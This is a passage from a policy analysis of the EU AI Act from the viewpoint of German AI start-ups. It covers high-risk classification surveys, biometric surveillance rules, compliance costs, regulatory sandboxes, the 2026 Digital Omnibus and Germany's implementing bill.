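The main problems with the 33 per cent figure are that the start-ups were not a random sample and that they classified themselves. About a third had not familiarised themselves with the AI Act before the survey, and its organisers did not control for how well respondents understood the law. The sample size is a smaller problem, because a random sample of 113 firms would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which would still leave the result well above 15 per cent.

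The questionnaire may also have encouraged respondents to answer "high-risk". Its introduction described high-risk AI as covering cars and aircraft, which the 2021 draft largely exempted, and "certain areas of usage" such as education and employment. Although the questionnaire linked to the annexes, a start-up that sold scheduling software to schools could easily have concluded from the introduction that its product was high-risk.

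According to Andreas Liebl of appliedAI, the survey's results were based on the Council's fourth compromise draft, not the Commission's text. The Council of the EU (2021) had already rewritten Article 6 and changed Annex III in its first compromise, so the start-ups were responding to different rules from those the Commission had proposed.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), funded by the Bavarian digital ministry, is a better study. It collected 2,451 uses of AI from the public descriptions of 628 German start-ups. Five language models classified each use under the adopted Act by majority vote, and two human reviewers then checked the results. The reviewers could not classify 69 of the start-ups. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4 per cent) had at least one high-risk use, 147 had transparency duties but no high-risk use, and 270 were low-risk. High-risk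 firms were concentrated in health, transport and human resources.

Before the human check, the models had labelled 197 of the 559 start-ups high-risk, or 35 per cent, close to the lower figure from the 2022 survey. The reviewers moved 55 of them to a lower class and added no others to the high-risk class. The models may have missed no high-risk firms, but the reviewers saw the models' labels before deciding, which may have made them less likely to look for missed cases.

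The appliedAI Institute for Europe concluded that the Commission's estimate does not apply to German AI start-ups, but this does not follow. The Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, while the institute classed each start-up by its riskiest use, and the start-ups had almost four uses each on average. If each of the 142 high-risk firms had only one high-risk use, about 6 per cent of all 2,451 uses would be high-risk. If all their uses were high-risk, and they had about as many as other firms, the share would be about 23 per cent. Most of the Commission's range lies between these figures.

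The researchers also left out the exemptions in Article 6(3) because there was no official guidance on them. Some of the 142 firms may therefore have no high-risk duties. The Commission published draft guidelines on the classification in May 2026, after the researchers had finished.

For the association's purposes, the share of firms may matter more than the share of applications, since a start-up with even one high-risk product needs the procedures for it, whatever else it sells. The best available estimate is that about a quarter of German AI start-ups have such a product. This is well below the 50 per cent at the top of the 2022 survey's range, and it does not measure how common high-risk systems are among larger firms or in the economy as a whole.

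### Biometric surveillance

The association signed a demand for stricter rules than the Commission's on one subject, remote biometric identification. The 2021 draft banned the police from using it in "real time" in public spaces, for example with cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. It allowed exceptions, with prior authorisation, for finding crime victims, preventing attacks and locating suspects of certain offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Ebers and colleagues expected ordinary police work to regularly meet the condition for suspects.

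In the joint statement, the European AI Forum warned of "indiscriminate mass surveillance" and asked for four changes to the ban. It should cover any technique with an equivalent effect, extend to private actors working for public authorities, have no exceptions based on the criminal offence, and include "post" identification, which means searching recordings afterwards. The draft ban generally stopped the police from scanning faces at a demonstration as it happened, but it did not stop them from identifying the participants from video a week later.

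Ebers and colleagues wanted a still broader ban that also covered companies acting for themselves, such as a shop that scans its customers' faces. In the European Commission's consultation before the draft, 55.4 per cent of responding citizens favoured a ban on biometric identification in public spaces, though respondents to such consultations are not a representative sample.

In its later papers, the KI Bundesverband did not pursue its 2021 demand that the AI Act itself contain a wider ban. On 26 January 2024, after negotiators had agreed on the Act, it called the surveillance of public space primarily a matter of security policy, which the bodies responsible for security should settle separately. It did not mention any ban. This does not strictly contradict the joint statement, since an association can oppose mass surveillance and want another law to deal with it.

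The adopted Act keeps the ban on real-time identification by the police and extends it to those who act on their behalf, as the joint statement had asked. The exceptions remain, but the one for suspects now applies only to offences on a shorter list that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Post identification is high-risk but legal. The police generally need authorisation to search recordings for a suspect, no later than 48 hours after they start, and may not use such systems in an untargeted way. The Act also bans the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build face recognition databases.

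Each member state decides by national law whether its police may use the exceptions for real-time identification. This leaves part of the question to national security policy, as the association wanted in 2024.

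## Compliance costs for small firms and regulatory sandboxes

### Why the same duties cost small firms more

In the nine-point paper, the German AI Association argued that even a uniform burden favours large companies, because they can comply more easily and cheaply for their size. Some compliance costs are fixed, so they come to less per employee as a firm grows. A company that sells hiring software, for example, needs procedures for managing risk whether it employs three people or 300.

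The association cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a precedent, claiming that it had hurt small advertising companies more than large ones and increased the market share of Google and Facebook. Its source was *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (2020) by Christian Peukert and colleagues, who tracked the outside technology services that more than 110,000 websites used before and after the GDPR took effect. They found that websites cut back on these services, and that most suppliers lost market share while Google gained.

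This supports the claim about Google. Google is the only winner named in the abstract, so the study is weaker support for the claim about Facebook. It is also only indirect evidence about fixed costs, because Peukert and colleagues measured which suppliers websites used, not what those suppliers spent on compliance. A website owner worried about fines might have dropped a small advertising firm and kept Google because it seemed safer.

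### What compliance would cost

In his 2022 testimony, Abbou objected to both kinds of conformity assessment. He wrote that only large companies could afford the outside experts and specialised audit firms that an external assessment requires. Self-assessment would avoid those fees, but he doubted that firms without their own audit staff could build the necessary quality management system. His objection to self-assessment matters more, because the draft let most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves.

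The Commission's own figures support him on this point. In the explanatory memorandum, it estimated that a provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. But the study behind its impact assessment estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain. An established maker of medical devices already has such a system and only needs to extend it, while a start-up usually has to build one.

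The 2022 survey by Hub France IA and its partners asked start-ups to estimate their compliance costs, and 63 of the 113 participants gave an answer. Half of those 63 expected costs between €160,000 and €330,000, which the survey report describes as the range in the Commission's impact assessment. Nearly 20 per cent expected to pay more. These figures were forecasts, since the firms had not yet had to comply. One French start-up with four staff called the cost "not estimable" because it had nobody responsible for quality management.

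The table divides the survey's range by the number of employees. Three employees is a realistic size for a start-up. Tina Klüwer of the Berlin start-up centre K.I.E.Z. wrote in the KI Bundesverband's July 2023 paper that German AI start-ups had three on average.

| Size of firm | Cost per employee if the total is €160,000 | Cost per employee if the total is €330,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 employees | €53,333 | €110,000 |
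| 300 employees | €533 | €1,100 |

The calculation assumes that both firms pay the same total. A firm with 300 employees may have more high-risk products to document, which would raise its costs, or an existing quality management system, which would lower them. But its total would have to be 100 times the start-up's for the two firms to have the same cost per employee.

For small firms too, costs can rise with the number of products. A German start-up that builds AI systems to order said in the survey that compliance costs could threaten its existence, because it expected to repeat the quality management and assessment work for each project. Other laws add further costs. The health care start-up that was considering giving up its brain-pressure system expected to pay €300,000 to €400,000 for certification under medical device law, after waiting about a year for a notified body.

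The survey's figure for start-ups considering relocating outside the EU or stopping AI development is less reliable. It is 16 per cent in the report's summary but about 12 per cent in the body, where about 16 per cent is the share that expected the AI Act to help their business. The simplest explanation is that someone copied the wrong number into the summary.

Respondents could choose several answers, so the two figures could also differ because one is a share of start-ups and the other a share of answers. Eighteen answers would be 16 per cent of the 113 start-ups but just under 13 per cent of the 142 answers. This is less likely, because the share expecting slower AI development is almost the same in both places, at 50 and 51 per cent. The survey measured what firms were considering, and many firms that consider relocating never do.

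### Vague guidance

Unclear rules also raise costs, because a firm without lawyers has to hire some to find out what it must do. In the joint statement, the European AI Forum asked for guidelines for each industry and application, written with AI developers. Abbou complained that the draft's language was so complex that the companies affected could not understand the law, let alone its consequences.

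The EU's main answer is harmonised standards, technical specifications that translate the Act's general requirements into practical steps. A provider that follows them benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the requirements the standards cover. But in written testimony to the Bundestag, *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz*, Kilian (2026) counted about 35 standards in development and estimated that a company often needs a four- or five-figure sum in euros just to license the relevant ones. Small firms can rarely afford to join the committees that write the standards.

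### Representative and error-free data

Article 10(3) of the 2021 draft required the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The European AI Forum called this unrealistic. Taken literally, it was, because a collection of 100,000 CVs will almost certainly contain a wrong date.

The seven associations gave a different reason, that even representative data can mislead and that bias can arise from any data set. This is true, but it supports checking for more than representativeness rather than dropping the requirement. They also wanted the law to distinguish harmful social bias from useful technical bias. For example, a factory camera that deliberately flags doubtful parts as faulty is biased but treats nobody unfairly.

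Abbou repeated the objection in 2022, although he wrote that the most common source of bias is data that under-represent the target population. He argued that developers could correct discrimination by changing the data or certain parameters, so the Commission should promote better data sets instead of punishing developers for using old ones. However, correcting a hiring program this way would only help later applicants, because the program would already have rejected others.

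Legislators largely accepted the objection. Under the adopted Act, data must be "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors" and complete for the system's purpose. A start-up therefore has to show reasonable care rather than perfection, but it must still judge how much care is enough.

### Should small providers have lighter duties?

The main reason to keep the duties on small providers is that their software can reach millions of people, as the Commission noted in its impact assessment. A full exemption could also hurt small firms' sales, because a cautious bank might prefer a supplier whose product had passed an assessment.

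The fixed-cost argument therefore supports lowering or sharing the costs more than it supports waiving the duties. The KI Bundesverband partly agreed. In a 2023 paper, it criticised the Council's plan to exempt microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, from the quality management requirement. It argued that start-ups want to grow and would soon need a quality management system anyway. It asked instead for public investment, training, examples of good practice and templates. But the same paper still favoured some lighter duties, calling for high-risk obligations to be more proportionate to a firm's size.

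Public funding can help a small firm without reducing anyone's protection. In the 2022 survey, 76 start-ups said they needed additional funding to cope with compliance costs.

### The start-ups' own sandboxes

A sandbox could also reduce costs by letting a firm find out what the law requires before it sells anything. Articles 53 to 55 of the 2021 draft provided for supervised sandboxes in which firms would follow an agreed plan. If a test revealed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the firm would have to reduce it immediately or suspend the work. Participants would remain liable for harm to others. They could reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for certain projects in the public interest, such as disease control. Small providers and start-ups would get priority access.

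In the joint statement, the European AI Forum proposed instead that start-ups and other innovators create their own sandboxes and follow a code of conduct, without having to involve supervisory authorities. Firms would have to comply fully once they left the sandbox, which the statement defined as the moment they found "product-market fit", when a product meets a real demand.

The plan has a sensible economic purpose, since a start-up that spends €160,000 on compliance before it knows whether anyone wants its product may waste the money. But product-market fit is a commercial milestone that the firm itself would judge, so it could postpone its duties by continuing to describe its product as an experiment.

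The plan also offers little protection to the people the product is tested on. To find out whether employers want a CV-screening tool, a start-up will probably need some of them to use it on real applicants. Those applicants could miss out on a job before the firm had assessed the tool for bias. Data protection and anti-discrimination law would still apply, but the high-risk duties would not. The joint statement did not propose a time limit, a maximum number of users, a consent requirement or a way to stop a dangerous test. It also left open who would write and enforce the code of conduct. Testing the tool only on old or invented CVs would be much less dangerous, but it can't show whether customers will pay.

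One respondent to the 2022 survey also criticised official sandboxes because paying customers "exist in the real world and not in sandboxes". Others worried about revealing trade secrets or wanted assurance that they would not be fined.

Article 60 of the adopted Act is a compromise that allows firms to test high-risk systems under real conditions outside a sandbox. The firm runs the test itself, but it needs an approved plan and generally the informed consent of the people involved. The test may last six months and be extended once for another six, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output. An applicant in such a test has protections that the joint statement did not provide.

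### What a sandbox should provide

The seven associations also wanted public sandboxes to provide active support as well as supervision. They asked for help with data, "heuristic knowledge" (presumably practical expertise) and computing power, which they said developers of modern AI need. They also asked for a report on each member state's progress, so that sandboxes would develop evenly across the EU. Many firms in the 2022 survey wanted similar support, including shared test data, specialists in their industry and advice on how to correct a system that did not comply.

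By July 2023 the KI Bundesverband expected less from sandboxes. It thought they could promote innovation in research but would mainly help companies with compliance, and would not make up for the innovation that the AI Act threatened. It argued that investors would hesitate because a system developed in a sandbox might never be usable outside it. But a start-up that develops the same system without a sandbox faces the same uncertainty and gets less advice.

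The Commission and the Council wanted to let each member state decide whether to set up a sandbox. Parliament wanted every member state to have at least one, and the adopted Act requires this by 2 August 2026. Access is generally free for SMEs. Participants remain liable for damage, but authorities may not fine them for breaches of the Act if they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. At the end, the authority writes a report that the provider can use as evidence in its conformity assessment.

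### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Parliament approved the final text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission's proposed amendments to the Act, on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication.

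The German AI Association (2026) broadly welcomed the proposal in its statement of 13 March 2026. It cited the Commission's projected savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 as a measure of the burden on firms, but that projection appears to cover the Commission's whole package of digital reforms, not just the AI amendments. The table compares the association's main requests with the outcome.

| Request in March 2026 | Final law |
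|---|---|
| Fixed starting dates for the high-risk rules | Yes: 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, 2 August 2028 for AI in products |
| Automatic postponement if standards are late | No |
| Quality management in proportion to size | Simplified rules for most SMEs |
| Presumption of conformity after a sandbox | No |
| Time to correct a first mistake made in good faith before any penalty | No |
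| No transfer of product laws to sector-specific regulation | Machinery transferred |

The dates match those the association asked for, though Parliament's negotiating position also had fixed dates. The Commission had wanted the rules to start after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with the same two dates as final deadlines. The association objected that companies could not plan around a decision whose timing was up to the Commission. Legislators acknowledged in the recitals that late standards and slow preparations by member states had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

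The delay gives small firms more time but does not by itself make compliance cheaper. Providers of systems already on the market when the rules take effect will generally not have to comply unless they significantly change their design. This helps start-ups that already have a product but puts later entrants at a disadvantage.

The changes to quality management could reduce costs more directly. The adopted Act allowed only microenterprises to meet parts of the requirement in a simplified way. The Omnibus extends this to all SMEs that have no partner or linked enterprises. The condition prevents large groups from using small subsidiaries to get easier treatment, but it can also exclude a start-up in which an industrial company owns a quarter of the shares. The savings depend on guidelines that the Commission has to write.

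The Omnibus also adds an explicit mention of SMEs and small mid-caps (companies that have outgrown the SME limits but have fewer than 750 employees) to the rules on quality management. This is a smaller change than the association suggested when it wrote that proportionality had previously been implied but not stated. Article 17(2) of the adopted Act already required quality management to be proportionate to the provider's size, as the 2021 draft had.

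Small mid-caps also gain access to the simplified technical documentation and lower limits on fines that SMEs already had. The association supported this because a single funding round or rapid hiring can push a company over the SME threshold. Companies that cross it now keep some relief, but so does a firm with 300 employees, the large firm in the calculation above, even though the relief was meant for small firms.

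In its nine-point paper of 2021, the association called for sector rules in place of a general AI law. By March 2026 it had reversed its position and wanted AI in regulated products to stay directly under the AI Act, because a small firm selling to several industries could then use one quality management system and one approach to documentation. It warned that separate sector rules would raise costs and lengthen approval times. Legislators nevertheless moved machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime, and the Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law by August 2028. Those requirements would probably apply to products such as Alexander Thamm GmbH's sensor system for robots.

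The Omnibus leaves the data rules in Article 10(3) unchanged but widens the permission to use sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The permission now also covers providers and users of AI systems that are not high-risk. The association had asked for it to apply where such use was "necessary", but legislators chose "strictly necessary".

### Sandboxes after the Omnibus

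Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to open their sandboxes, a year longer than before. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, may also set up an EU-wide sandbox for systems under its own supervision, with priority access for start-ups, SMEs and small mid-caps. The Commission must adopt common rules for how sandboxes operate and are governed, which partly achieves the harmonisation that the seven associations wanted in 2021.

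The German AI Association had warned that the firms most in need of help would stay away from sandboxes if admission took too much paperwork, and it called for binding deadlines for decisions. The adopted Act already required the Commission's common rules to ensure that applicants get a decision within three months.

The KI Bundesverband's main request was a presumption of conformity for any system that successfully completed a sandbox. This would have addressed the uncertainty it had complained about in 2023, but it would also have given great weight to a test of limited length and scope, run with the help of an authority that wants its sandbox to succeed. Legislators kept the existing rule, under which other authorities and notified bodies must take the sandbox report into account positively but can still find that the system does not comply.

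### Germany's implementing bill

The German government introduced its bill to implement the AI Act, the KI-MIG, on 9 March 2026. The bill named the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecoms and energy networks, as the main supervisory authority, with 43 posts for its new tasks. It also required at least one sandbox by 2 August 2026, the EU deadline at the time. If the authority did not respond within 30 days to a firm's application for a real-world test, the firm could treat the test as approved. The final law may differ from the bill.

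Kilian welcomed the 30-day rule but thought many firms would avoid the sandbox for fear of drawing the supervisors' attention. He proposed that a separate innovation team within the agency run it, and that the agency judge the team by how many companies completed the programme rather than how many violations it found. This would make the sandbox more attractive but also give the team a reason to let weak systems through. He also wanted small firms to be able to enter as whole companies, since few of them work on only one use of AI.

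Kilian accepted that completing a sandbox probably could not create a presumption of conformity under the Act. He proposed instead that the agency guide each firm through its conformity assessment during the sandbox, free of charge, with training and an analysis of missing tests. The final report would contain the evidence the firm needed. Unlike the self-run sandboxes of 2021, this plan would lower a start-up's costs without postponing its duties.
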